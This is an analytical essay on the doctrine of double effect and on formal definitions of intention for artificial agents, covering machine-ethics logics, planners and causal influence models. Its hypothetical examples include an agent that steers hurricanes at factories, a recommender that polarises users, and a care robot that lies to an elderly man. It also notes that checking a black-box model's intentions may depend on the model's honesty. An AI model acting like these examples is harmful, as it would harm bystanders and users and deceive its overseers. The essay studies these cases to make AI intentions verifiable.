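Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that one of the pilots asks whether he may drop his bombs. If intention matters, we have to answer that he may if he would be doing it to destroy the facility, but not if he would be doing it to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. The pilot ought to be thinking about the facility, the hospital and the war, but we would be telling him to examine his own intentions instead.

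Thomson makes the same point about a doctor whose dying patient asks for a fatal dose of morphine, in a passage that Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, discusses. Whether the doctor may give it should depend on the patient's condition and wishes, Thomson thinks, and not on what the doctor would be trying to achieve. (Philosophers often contrast this with a doctor who gives morphine only for pain and foresees that it will shorten the patient's life. Specialists in palliative care regard the medical premise as a myth, since opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly.)

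T. M. Scanlon agrees that intentions don't determine whether an action is permissible. He thinks a bad intention shows that something was wrong with how the person reasoned, and that we can criticize the person for that.

McMahan replies that people who are still deciding usually have no settled intention to examine, because what they intend will depend on what they conclude. But the terror bomber already has a plan and wants to know whether he may carry it out. Thomson would agree that frightening the enemy doesn't justify killing children, so it isn't odd to tell the bomber that he may not.

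Thomson's story of Alfred is harder to answer. Alfred wants his dying wife dead sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, and that if his intention made this wrong, he would have to let her die. McMahan answers that Alfred may give her the drug, and may even be required to, but not in order to kill her. His unwillingness to act on any better intention doesn't make the bad one acceptable. This answer is incomplete, because as long as Alfred believes the drug is poison, he has no decent reason to give it to her. McMahan therefore separates what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given a person's beliefs. If the cure is so rare that Alfred has no duty to part with it, McMahan thinks the rest of us should encourage him to give it to her, even though he believes he would be murdering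 her.

Scanlon's example is a woman who rescues a man she hates, only because her political rival would inherit money if he died. It is obviously permissible for her to save him. A defender of the doctrine might say that she should save him for the right reason, but Scanlon objects that people can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers that the doctrine doesn't require the best reason, only one that isn't wrongful, and keeping money from a rival by saving a life isn't wrongful. He also thinks Scanlon's objection would excuse too much. Someone who cares nothing for a stranger in danger, and would gain nothing by helping, can't choose to care either, but we still say that this person ought to help.

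Frances Kamm puts the objection from the victims' point of view. The children die in the same way whichever pilot comes, so they can't point to anything affecting them as a reason why only the terror bomber should stay at home. McMahan tests this with a case in which a man's enemy is about to murder him. You may stand aside, because you could stop the murder only by firing a gun that would break several of your bones. It doesn't follow that you may shoot the man yourself a moment earlier to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would be no worse off. Philosophers who think killing is worse than letting die have to accept that it matters which of these you do, although this is a fact about you and makes no difference to his fate. They can't then dismiss intention merely because it is a fact about the agent. This is a good argument against Kamm and Thomson, who both accept the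 distinction between killing and letting die in many cases, but it has no force against someone who thinks that only consequences matter.

Holton defends examining one's own intentions on practical grounds. People under pressure are good at persuading themselves that their case is an exception, as lawyers in the George W. Bush administration did when they defined torture narrowly enough to exclude waterboarding. A firm resolution not to torture protects people from such reasoning, but to keep it they have to ask what they are trying to do to the prisoner. Holton concedes that this doesn't restore the doctrine, since someone who behaves well without consulting any resolution has done nothing wrong.

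McMahan also makes a large concession. He imagines a commander who has two pilots available for a justified raid on the facility. One has the right intention but would probably miss or get shot down. The other is an excellent pilot but would fly only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway because the success of the mission matters more. If that's right, someone who decides which agents to use may sometimes care more about what they will do than about why. But the commander can disregard the second pilot's motive only because the example guarantees that this pilot will bomb the facility. A real commander would have no such guarantee, and would want to know what the pilot would do if the hospital turned out to be empty.

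### What an intention does

Bratman (1987) gave an account of intention that answers this kind of question. He treats intentions as parts of plans. People usually adopt plans before they are complete, and these plans shape what they think and do later. His version of the bombers example, with a munitions plant and a school, is now a standard one. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says he is mainly interested in the everyday psychology behind the moral principle, rather than the principle itself. His account could therefore be right even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about permissibility.

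On this account, an intention has three roles, one of which is to set problems for further planning. If you intend to go to a wedding in another city, you have to work out how to get there. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the wards are full and how strong the hospital roof is. The tactical bomber has to work out how to destroy the facility. If he takes his duty to minimize harm seriously, he may also study the hospital's timetable, but to find the hour when the wards are emptiest.

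An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. If you intend to go to a wedding, you can't also agree to work that day. Suppose the air force is considering a raid on a nearby railway the day before, which would alarm the enemy into evacuating the hospital (the example is close to one of Bratman's own). The terror bomber has to oppose the railway raid or give up his plan, while the tactical bomber can support it and has an extra reason to, because it would get the children out.

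Finally, an agent who intends an outcome keeps track of it and adjusts to bring it about. Suppose both pilots learn mid-flight that the children have moved to a school ten miles away. The terror bomber turns toward the school, or goes home if he can't reach it. The tactical bomber still bombs the facility. If the enemy had moved the weapons instead, only the tactical bomber would change course.

The test does not depend on what either pilot feels. The tactical bomber would still fly past the school even if he were pleased that the children will die, and the terror bomber would still turn toward it even if he were weeping. The test also doesn't rely on people's judgments about what somebody did "intentionally", which Joshua Knobe found to depend partly on whether they disapprove of the result.

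The same roles can describe an agent that has no feelings. The agent that aims hurricanes at factories, for instance, would have to find out where the factories are, reject plans that would shelter them, and redirect its storms. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* turns these roles into a formal theory, meant partly as a specification for artificial agents. The theory states the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, which determine how firmly the agent is committed to that goal.

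### Doubts about the test

The roles are better as evidence of an intention than as a definition. In arguing for a "doctrine of triple effect", Kamm took them to imply that a person who intends something looks for ways to achieve it and tries another if the first one fails. Liao (2008) gives a counterexample in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts. You notice that it contains a kind he is fatally allergic to, and you pass him the tray. You didn't look for a way to kill him, and we can add that you wouldn't try again if he decided not to eat. But Liao says you still clearly intended to kill him.

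Liao seems right about this, but the plans your intention rules out still reveal it. If you pass the nuts in order to kill him, you can't also warn him about them. Someone who passed the tray only out of politeness would have every reason to warn him.

Bumpus (2000), in *Aiming and Intending*, notes that philosophers have struggled to say exactly what it is to intend something as a means. Bennett once proposed defining it by asking what the person would have done if the effect were not going to follow. He later gave up the definition but kept the question, which he thought was the most promising way to tell the two bombers apart.

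Another puzzle is how the tactical bomber can avoid intending deaths that he thought hard about before deciding to go ahead. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, argues that a rational decision has to include the costs that made it difficult. A father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school hasn't properly made up his mind if he chooses the interview and merely predicts that nobody will collect the child. He has to decide to leave the child there. Likewise, the bomber has to decide on a raid that kills children. If people intended everything they decided on, there would be no merely foreseen side effects.

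Bratman's solution is that people choose a whole course of events but needn't intend all of it. A pilot with a personal policy against killing children can't consistently make their deaths part of his plan, so he doesn't intend them. Rozeboom objects that a pilot with no such policy can also foresee the deaths without intending them. He proposes instead that people give each option a goal while they are still considering it. The pilot considers bombing the facility in order to weaken the enemy, and he keeps that goal if he chooses the raid. He accepts that the children will die, but killing them was never the raid's goal. This fits the three roles well, because merely accepting the deaths gives him nothing to arrange and no reason to pursue the children when they move.

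Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, doubts that the difference in intention explains the moral difference. Suppose both pilots believe that destroying the munitions and killing the children would each weaken the enemy. Then the terror bomber had a harmless way to pursue his goal and chose a horrible one, which is wrong on any view. Di Nucci thinks we condemn him for that choice, so we don't need the doctrine. But if a single bomb does both things, the terror bomber's raid is no deadlier than the tactical bomber's, and only his aim lets us say that he chose the horrible method. Di Nucci accepts that the two pilots have different attitudes to the deaths, but denies that the difference between means and side effects makes one of them worse.

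If instead the tactical bomber just doesn't believe that killing children would help, he might have killed them if he had believed it would. Bratman allows for something similar in his version, where the pilots have different options. He says the pilot who bombs the munitions plant may be just as inclined to bomb a school if that is the only kind of raid available.

This need not trouble someone judging the actual raid, since the pilot did not aim at any children, but it matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust him with the next mission. An agent that cools its building with fans because they are easier to use than hurricanes has no harmful aim today, and it would pass every test that Bratman's account suggests. If the fans broke down, it might turn to the factories. A limit on aims would have to rule out that plan in advance, even when the agent has no use for it.

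## Double effect written as rules for machines

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to give machines moral rules, have rewritten the doctrine of double effect as conditions that a program can check. This requires them to define "means" and "intention", which philosophers can often trust readers to recognise.

### A logic with an operator for intention

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a formal language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. The "event" part records what happens and when. An action can start or end a condition, such as a trolley being on track 2, and a condition that has started holds until something ends it. The "cognitive" part adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, and the "deontic" part adds one for what it ought to do. A programmer can write that an agent intends, at noon,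 for a certain person to be alive at one o'clock, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can work out what follows.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes a "problem of side-effects" in which a logic counts foreseen consequences as intended. Suppose the tactical bomber knows that the facility will blow up if and only if the children die. In some logics, if he intends the explosion, he automatically intends the deaths, so the doctrine can't distinguish him from the terror bomber. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid the usual possible-worlds semantics and define intention by the rules of proof that apply to it.

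Their conditions resemble Mangan's. An action complies with the doctrine if:

1. The program can't prove that the action is forbidden.
2. The action's net utility is above some positive threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

For net utility, let $\alpha_I$ be the conditions that the action starts, $\alpha_T$ the conditions that it ends, and $\mu(f,y)$ the value of condition $f$ at moment $y$. An action at time $t$ passes if

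$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\left(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\right)>\gamma,$$

where $H$ is how far ahead the program looks and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose that the agent should wish it didn't have to act at all, but they leave this out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other situations.

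The program tests whether a bad effect is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in it. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means. The test was tried on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so replacing two deaths with one meets the threshold in both cases. When the program deletes the third person from the switch case, the other two still survive, so it permits the switch. When it deletes the third person from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley, so it rejects the push. The two calculations took about four seconds in total.

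This shows that the agent needed the person, but not that it needed the death. The program therefore avoids Bennett's point that the terror bomber needs the children only to look dead, but the test is crude. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of hitting a window with a bat, the program has to delete the window as well as the bat, and once the window is deleted, it can't break regardless of what anyone does with a bat.

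The programmers state that the agent ought to save the two people and that the agent believes this, and the program concludes by a short proof that the agent intends to save them. Even when the agent pushes the third person onto the track, the program never concludes that the agent intends that person's death, and the push fails only the condition on means.

### Acting because of an effect

Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds a possibility between aiming at an effect and merely foreseeing it. In Kamm's example, you want to have fun with your friends, but you wouldn't hold a party if you had to clean up alone. You expect your guests to feel indebted and help. You hold the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

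Kamm defends turning the trolley in the loop case by distinguishing between acting because an effect will occur and acting in order to bring it about. The loop case is one of six trolley problems that Pereira and Saptawijaya turned into programs in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. The side track leads back to the main track, so the trolley would return and kill the five people there if a heavy man on the loop did not slow it down enough for them to escape. The ordinary doctrine seems to forbid turning the trolley, because hitting the man is a means of saving the five. On Kamm's view, the agent turns the trolley to remove the original threat. This creates a new problem, that the trolley will return, which the man's presence happens to solve. The agent acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. If the loop were empty and the agent pushed a man onto it,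 Kamm's principle would forbid the push, because its only purpose would be to make the trolley hit him.

Pereira and Saptawijaya cite John Mikhail's finding that ordinary people tend to judge it impermissible to turn the trolley in the loop case, and Michael Otsuka's statement that most moral philosophers think it permissible.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a case of this kind but don't simulate it. They treat triple effect as a weaker form of their own conditions that lets an agent use a harm as a means if it doesn't explicitly intend the harm. One could get this weaker form by dropping the condition on means and keeping the one on intention. But the push in their simulation fails only the condition on means, so the program would then permit it, while Kamm's principle does not. To prevent this, the programmers would have to prohibit pushing people or add a rule that lets the program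 prove that someone who pushes a person to stop a trolley intends to harm that person.

Pereira and Saptawijaya get the verdicts they want by writing a rule for each case. Their program works out the consequences of each decision, discards any that involve "intentional killing", and gives priority to those that lead to fewer deaths. Under double effect, it classes a killing in the loop case as intentional if the object that slows the trolley is human. Under triple effect, it does so only if the agent put the human there. The program can handle some changes to the story. For example, if there is a rock beside the man on the footbridge, it selects pushing the rock. But it has no general definition of acting because of an effect, so it would not help with a case that the programmers had not already settled.

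Kamm's doctrine of triple effect would also loosen a limit on an agent's aims. Suppose the fans that cool a data centre would overload the local grid if a neighbouring factory stayed open, but their hot air will force the factory to close. An agent that runs the fans because the factory will close does nothing extra to close it. The doctrine might excuse this agent, even though the closure was part of its reason for running the fans.

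### Causes and plans

In 2016 Bentzen proposed a formal model of actions, causes, intentions and utilities, in which the doctrine of double effect permits an action if a certain formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) builds this model into software for a robot that can explain its verdicts. A person first writes down which events cause which others, how good or bad each event is, and what the agent intends by each action. The program then counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first.

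In one example, a care robot tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes this lie, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a value of −1 and his health a value of +5, and the robot intends only his health. But he wouldn't have exercised without the false belief, so the program classes the belief as a means and forbids the lie.

The program's answer is more doubtful in the case of an overloaded boat, which will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. The program permits this because that person would have drowned anyway, so the crew's action does not count as a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, it would permit the shooting in McMahan's example, where a man is shot for his organs just before his enemy murders him, unless someone had labelled the shooting as bad in itself.

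Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, apply the doctrine to a sequence of actions. They use an automated planner, a program that takes a starting state, a set of possible actions and a list of goals, and searches for actions that achieve the goals. A plan complies with the doctrine if no action in it is bad in itself, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, no harm is a means to a goal, and the total utility of the final state is positive.

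A fact counts as a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make a goal fail. This test could distinguish normal cooling from a hurricane attack, whereas counting hurricanes could not. In the plan that attacks factories, their ruin is a means because the building stays hot if we delete it. A storm that the cooling fans happened to cause is only a side effect, since the building would cool without it.

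The program may have to try many combinations of deletions. Suppose a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that an object becomes visible. Deleting the illumination from just one action leaves the object visible, so the program has to try deleting it from both. It also can't rely on always deleting every occurrence. If the plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but deleting one does. With 20 occurrences there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million.

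Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete. If a plan breaks the condition on means, this is easy to confirm once the right combination is found. Showing that no such combination exists can take exponential time in the worst cases, as far as anyone knows. Checking a plan against utilitarianism requires the program to compare the plan's result with every other state the agent could have reached. That problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

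Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had sketched a simpler test for planners. Under this test, one effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions may contribute to different parts of the goal. For example, a robot might wake a patient to take her pulse and then water her plants. Under the simpler test, waking her would count as a means of watering the plants.

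Their own condition on total utility is also flawed, because it adds up the utility of every fact in the final state, including facts the plan did not affect. If the model includes 1,000 people who were never in danger and counts +1 for each of them being alive, a plan that kills five people to save one will easily meet the condition.

### A drone that may not sacrifice itself

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, consider a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which will save the civilians but leave the factory exposed, or it can go on to destroy the launcher. Their version of the doctrine forbids the drone to block the missile, because the drone's destruction is a bad effect and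 a means of saving the civilians.

This verdict is strange, and Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Part of the problem is that the program forbids using any bad effect as a means, however minor, whereas the traditional doctrine lets surgeons amputate limbs. The designers also entered the drone's destruction as what saves the civilians. The drone actually saves them by blocking the missile, and they would be just as safe if the drone survived.

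Whether the drone may continue its mission depends on how the program judges proportion. The designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone undamaged. If every bad effect needs only one good effect to justify it, the drone may continue, because saving the factory justifies the harm. If every good effect has to justify some bad effect, the drone may not continue, because keeping it undamaged doesn't justify harming the civilians. A programmer can't tell which rule to use from Mangan's requirement of a "proportionately serious reason".

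### Lists and labels

All of these programs need a complete list of effects. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows every effect of each decision, and they keep the list short by including only facts that the decision changes. This works for a drone in a thought experiment, but if driving to the supermarket changes who will be born, nobody could finish listing the facts that the drive changes.

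The condition on means may not need the full list of effects. A program could start from the goal and work backwards through its causes, since a storm next spring can't be a means of cooling a building today. Net utility is harder to calculate, because looking further ahead keeps adding effects. A program could use probabilities, so that the distant storms would roughly cancel out, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version can't handle uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) offers a way to do so for the same family of logics, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) considers plans with uncertain outcomes.

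A designer can also forget to list something important, such as the fish in the river, even in a much smaller setting. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that people writing the criteria for a task often can't anticipate unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, so it adds a separate check of what the agent did. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) limits the list by contract. It defines an action as having a side effect only if the action changes a designated component, such as a financial ledger or a database, and the agent can't freely and instantly undo the change. This is a sensible way to decide what an insurer covers, but it protects the river only if the contract names it.

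The programs also need labels for which effects are good and which are bad. There are too many possible effects to label one by one, but a rule such as "any death is bad" covers many of them, and a machine can learn some of the labels. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a robot that is uncertain whether killing three people is good or bad, and whether baking them a cake is. After it observes people praising a cake and condemning a death, its confidence that the doctrine permits the killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a human user and a language model together turn principles such as beneficence into rules for a planner.

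Language models could probably also supply some of the everyday knowledge that programmers otherwise enter by hand. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which builds a logic for a different moral theory, has to state explicitly that murdering a rival candidate will get you a secure job only if nobody murders you. A trained network might do this well, but its knowledge of what people consider harmful doesn't tell us what it is aiming at.

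### Where the intention comes from

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest either building a new system around their conditions or adding a layer that checks whether an existing system's actions comply with them. They say the existing system could be a neural network, as long as it exposes the necessary information, including its intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it.

They use an example of two self-driving cars to show that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether an action complies with the doctrine. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so it violates the doctrine, while the other complies. Knowing what a system values isn't enough either. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but they don't intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed.

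A planner meets the requirement easily because its goals are on a list. The care robot's programmers wrote down its intention, and Bonnemains and colleagues assume that their drone never intends a bad outcome. A trained network has no such list, and although its training reward and instructions show what its designers encouraged and what a user wants, it may have learned to aim at something else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that a complete black box would be "impossible to verify", and that asking it what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

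An incomplete record of intentions could even make a bad system look good. An agent meets their third condition if the program proves that the agent intends something good and fails to prove that the agent intends something bad. The agent would therefore pass if an engineer entered "cool the building" as its intention and knew nothing about its other aims.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "deontological agent", and one of its articles states the doctrine of double effect. Under this article, intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, but causing harm that is merely foreseen as a side effect may be permissible. A language model can read this rule without a list of effects or a table of utilities. But to follow it, the model has to judge its own intentions, and anyone checking that judgment needs another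 way to find out what the model intends.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tries to estimate intention from an agent's behaviour with an "intention quotient", which measures where the agent's chance of bringing about an outcome falls between the lowest and highest chances it could have achieved. If the agent could have made the outcome anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely and made it 70 per cent likely, the quotient is 0.75. Calculating the quotient doesn't require access to the agent's thoughts, but a high quotient on its own doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. An agent that empties all its hot water into the river because that is the cheapest way to cool the building could score 1 for killing the fish. To tell whether it was aiming to kill them, we would also need to know whether it would still use the river if the fish were certain to die anyway.

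## Defining intention by what the agent would do if the effect were guaranteed

Suppose the fish in the river were going to die whatever the agent did. If the agent would still empty its hot water there, killing the fish wasn't its reason for doing so. If it would be just as willing to leave the river alone, killing them was at least part of its reason.

Bennett asked what the two bombers would have done if the deaths were not going to follow. Here we ask what they would do if the deaths were going to happen anyway. The terror bomber would have no reason to bomb, but the tactical bomber would still have a facility to destroy.

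Several researchers have built a formal definition of intention on this question. The care robot's programmers had to write down what it intended, but under this definition a program can work out an agent's intentions from the agent's beliefs, the value the agent puts on each outcome, and the other actions open to the agent. There are competing definitions, and *Towards Responsible AI* describes agreement on a formal one as an open problem. It notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt "the road to hell".

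### Diagrams and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. One node stands for the system's decision about which posts to show, another for the user's opinions, and a third for clicks, which are the system's utility. Arrows run from the posts to the opinions, and from both of these to the clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks by choosing posts that interest the user. But the diagram also contains a path through the user's opinions, which the system could use by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

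An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. The other arrows show only which variables can influence which. To calculate anything, we also need a rule that gives the value of each variable except the decision from the variables that point to it, and probabilities for the chance factors outside the diagram. Everitt and colleagues call a diagram with these additions a structural causal influence model. The decision has no rule until the agent adopts a policy, which specifies what the agent does given what it observes.

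An intervention replaces one of the model's rules. If we set the user's opinions to "moderate", they stay moderate whatever posts appear. This cuts the arrow from posts to opinions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Learning that the user is moderate is different, because it might be a clue to what the system has been showing them.

We can also set a variable to the value it would have had if the agent had acted differently. For instance, we can ask how many clicks an ordinary post would get if the user held the opinions that polarising posts would have produced. We use this operation to define intention, by changing the agent's action but holding one effect at the value the original action would have produced.

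### Removing people from the tracks

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses an influence diagram to explain how people infer one another's intentions. In the diagram, a person can switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. This person assigns a utility of 5 to saving the five, −1 to the death of the one, and a tiny negative utility to throwing the switch.

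The method first finds the agent's best policy and the best outcome the agent can foresee from it. It then removes nodes from the diagram to see whether the best policy changes. The agent intends the smallest set of outcomes whose removal would change that policy. In the trolley problem, if we remove the one person, the agent still throws the switch, so that person's death is a side effect. If we remove the five, the agent has no reason to throw the switch, so it intended to save them.

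In the loop case, where hitting a man stops the trolley from coming back to kill the five, the agent intends the hit but not the man's death, since the trolley would stop even if he survived. The method of removing nodes does not capture Kamm's distinction between acting because of the hit and acting in order to bring it about, since it classifies the hit as intended whenever the agent wouldn't have acted without it.

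Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also invented a case with two switches. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and nobody is on a further branch off the side track. Throwing the first switch spares the one person but sends the trolley toward the five, which looks monstrous unless the agent also plans to throw the second switch and divert the trolley onto the empty branch. The method applies to the whole policy, so throwing the second switch counts as part of what the agent intends.

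They then asked 100 people online about a man called Hank who throws the switch, using eleven arrangements of victims, some of which included Hank's brother. In every arrangement, people were more likely to think that Hank acted to save those on one track than to kill those on the other. They were most likely to suspect that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he turned the trolley toward his brother. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers.

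The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had five adjustable parameters, although a version with three did almost as well. It is still good evidence that people reason roughly this way about Hank. But the model also starts by assuming that Hank probably doesn't want anybody dead, which may be reasonable for a stranger near a railway but not for an unfamiliar program.

### Louis, Rufus and Sibella

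Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, hold effects fixed instead of removing them. In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and Sibella's is worth 0. Prison would be worth −200, but we can assume he is sure he won't be caught.

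Planting the bomb scores 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, perhaps of a heart attack, leaving the bomb at home would also score 100. Louis would have no reason to plant it, so he intended to kill Rufus. If Sibella were going to die anyway but Rufus weren't, leaving the bomb at home would score 0 and Louis would still plant it, so he didn't intend to kill Sibella.

Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb still scores 100. If we guarantee only one death, staying at home scores 50, so he would still plant the bomb to get the other. If we tested the deaths one at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let us guarantee several effects together. When both deaths are certain, staying at home scores 100, so he intended both.

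Testing effects together can bring in effects that don't matter. In the first version of the story, guaranteeing both deaths also takes away Louis's reason to plant the bomb, but only because one of them is Rufus's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the set of effects to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. Rufus's death is enough by itself, so Sibella's is excluded.

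In general, let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$. Let $EU(a'; O'_a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a'$ instead, while an intervention holds the variables in the set $O'$ at the values they would have had under $a$. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing $a$ if the variable belongs to some set $O'$ for which

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a'; O'_a),$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ satisfies the same inequality. The alternative only has to be as good as the original action, not better.

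$REF(a)$ is the reference set, the list of alternative actions we compare with $a$. The 2015 method in effect compared the agent's policy with every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a shorter list, often containing only the option of doing nothing, because the full list can be enormous and comparing an action with every alternative can give the wrong answer about what the agent intended.

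A program could take a long time to search for the right set of effects, just as it could to try every combination of deletions in a plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that the problem is intractable in general, but point out that an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes, so in practice the program could stop after trying small sets.

### The hurricanes in numbers

Suppose a cool building adds 10 to the agent's score, running the fans subtracts 1, and idling scores 0. The agent can also direct storms at factories, which subtracts another 1 but makes cooling easier and adds 4. Cooling the building while directing storms scores 10 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 12, compared with 10 − 1 = 9 for cooling it without them, so the agent directs the storms.

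Now suppose that storms are going to strike the same factories whatever the agent does. Normal cooling would bring the same benefit of 4 without the cost of directing anything, and would score 13. This is more than 12, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose directed cooling. It intended the strikes. (Whether it also counts as intending to cool the building depends on which alternatives are in the reference set.)

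A second agent can only cool normally or idle. Its fans randomly cause storms, which earn it no reward. If the storms were guaranteed to happen anyway, idling would still score 0 and cooling would still score 9. The agent would still run the fans, so it didn't intend the storms. If the building were instead guaranteed to be cool, idling would score 10, and the agent would idle rather than cool for 9. It therefore intended to cool the building. These scores don't depend on the number of storms.

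The test can count a side effect as intended if it is useful, even when the agent does nothing to direct it. Suppose the second agent's fans are certain to send storms at the factories without being directed, and the strikes are again worth 4. Normal cooling now scores 13. Idling would score 10 if a cool building were guaranteed, 4 if the strikes were guaranteed, and 14 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes idling score higher than normal cooling, so the agent counts as intending both.

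The test counts the strikes as intended because the agent would keep the fans running even when the building was already cool, just to hit the factories. It would gain 4 and lose 1 by doing so. If the bonus were only 0.5, the agent would switch the fans off once the building was cool, and the strikes would be a side effect under the test. Counting them as intended may seem harsh, since the agent would have run the fans even without the bonus, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for the trolley. If the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people, someone who throws the switch intends both to kill him and to save the five.

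The agent with the quieter pump is another example. Suppose noise in the street lowers the agent's score by 3, and a silent pump lowers it by 1 more than a loud one. The loud pump scores 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 and the silent pump scores 8. If the street were going to be quiet anyway, the loud pump would score 9 and the agent would choose it, so the agent intended to keep the street quiet. That seems a fair description of a considerate agent.

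### Outcomes the agent can't influence

So far the definition identifies the variables that an agent intends to affect, but not the values it intends them to take. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation is dangerous. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the best of the values it thinks the variable could take, which in this case is a cure.

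*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this addition can give absurd results. In its example, a recommender system chooses programmes to keep a user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the system, even better than ordinary watching. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to fall asleep, which it can do nothing to bring about, but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it chose the programme to produce.

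Ward and colleagues' solution is to ask what the agent intends in each *setting*, meaning each way that the chance factors could turn out. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to a set $Y$, and the setting to a collection $W$, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\right].$$

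The left side is the expected utility of what the agent actually does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$, but only in the settings in $W$. Strictly, each outcome can have its own collection of settings. Neither $Y$ nor $W$ may include anything unnecessary.

Suppose the user is awake on nine evenings out of ten and watches a good programme for one hour and a dull one not at all. On the tenth evening, the user falls asleep and the app plays for eight hours whatever the programme is. A good programme averages 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 hours per evening, and a dull one averages 0.8. If we guarantee an hour of watching whenever the user is awake, the dull programme also averages 1.7 hours. We don't have to guarantee anything about the tenth evening, so the system intends only the ordinary watching.

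More generally, if every policy would lead to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so the minimality requirement removes that setting from $W$. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

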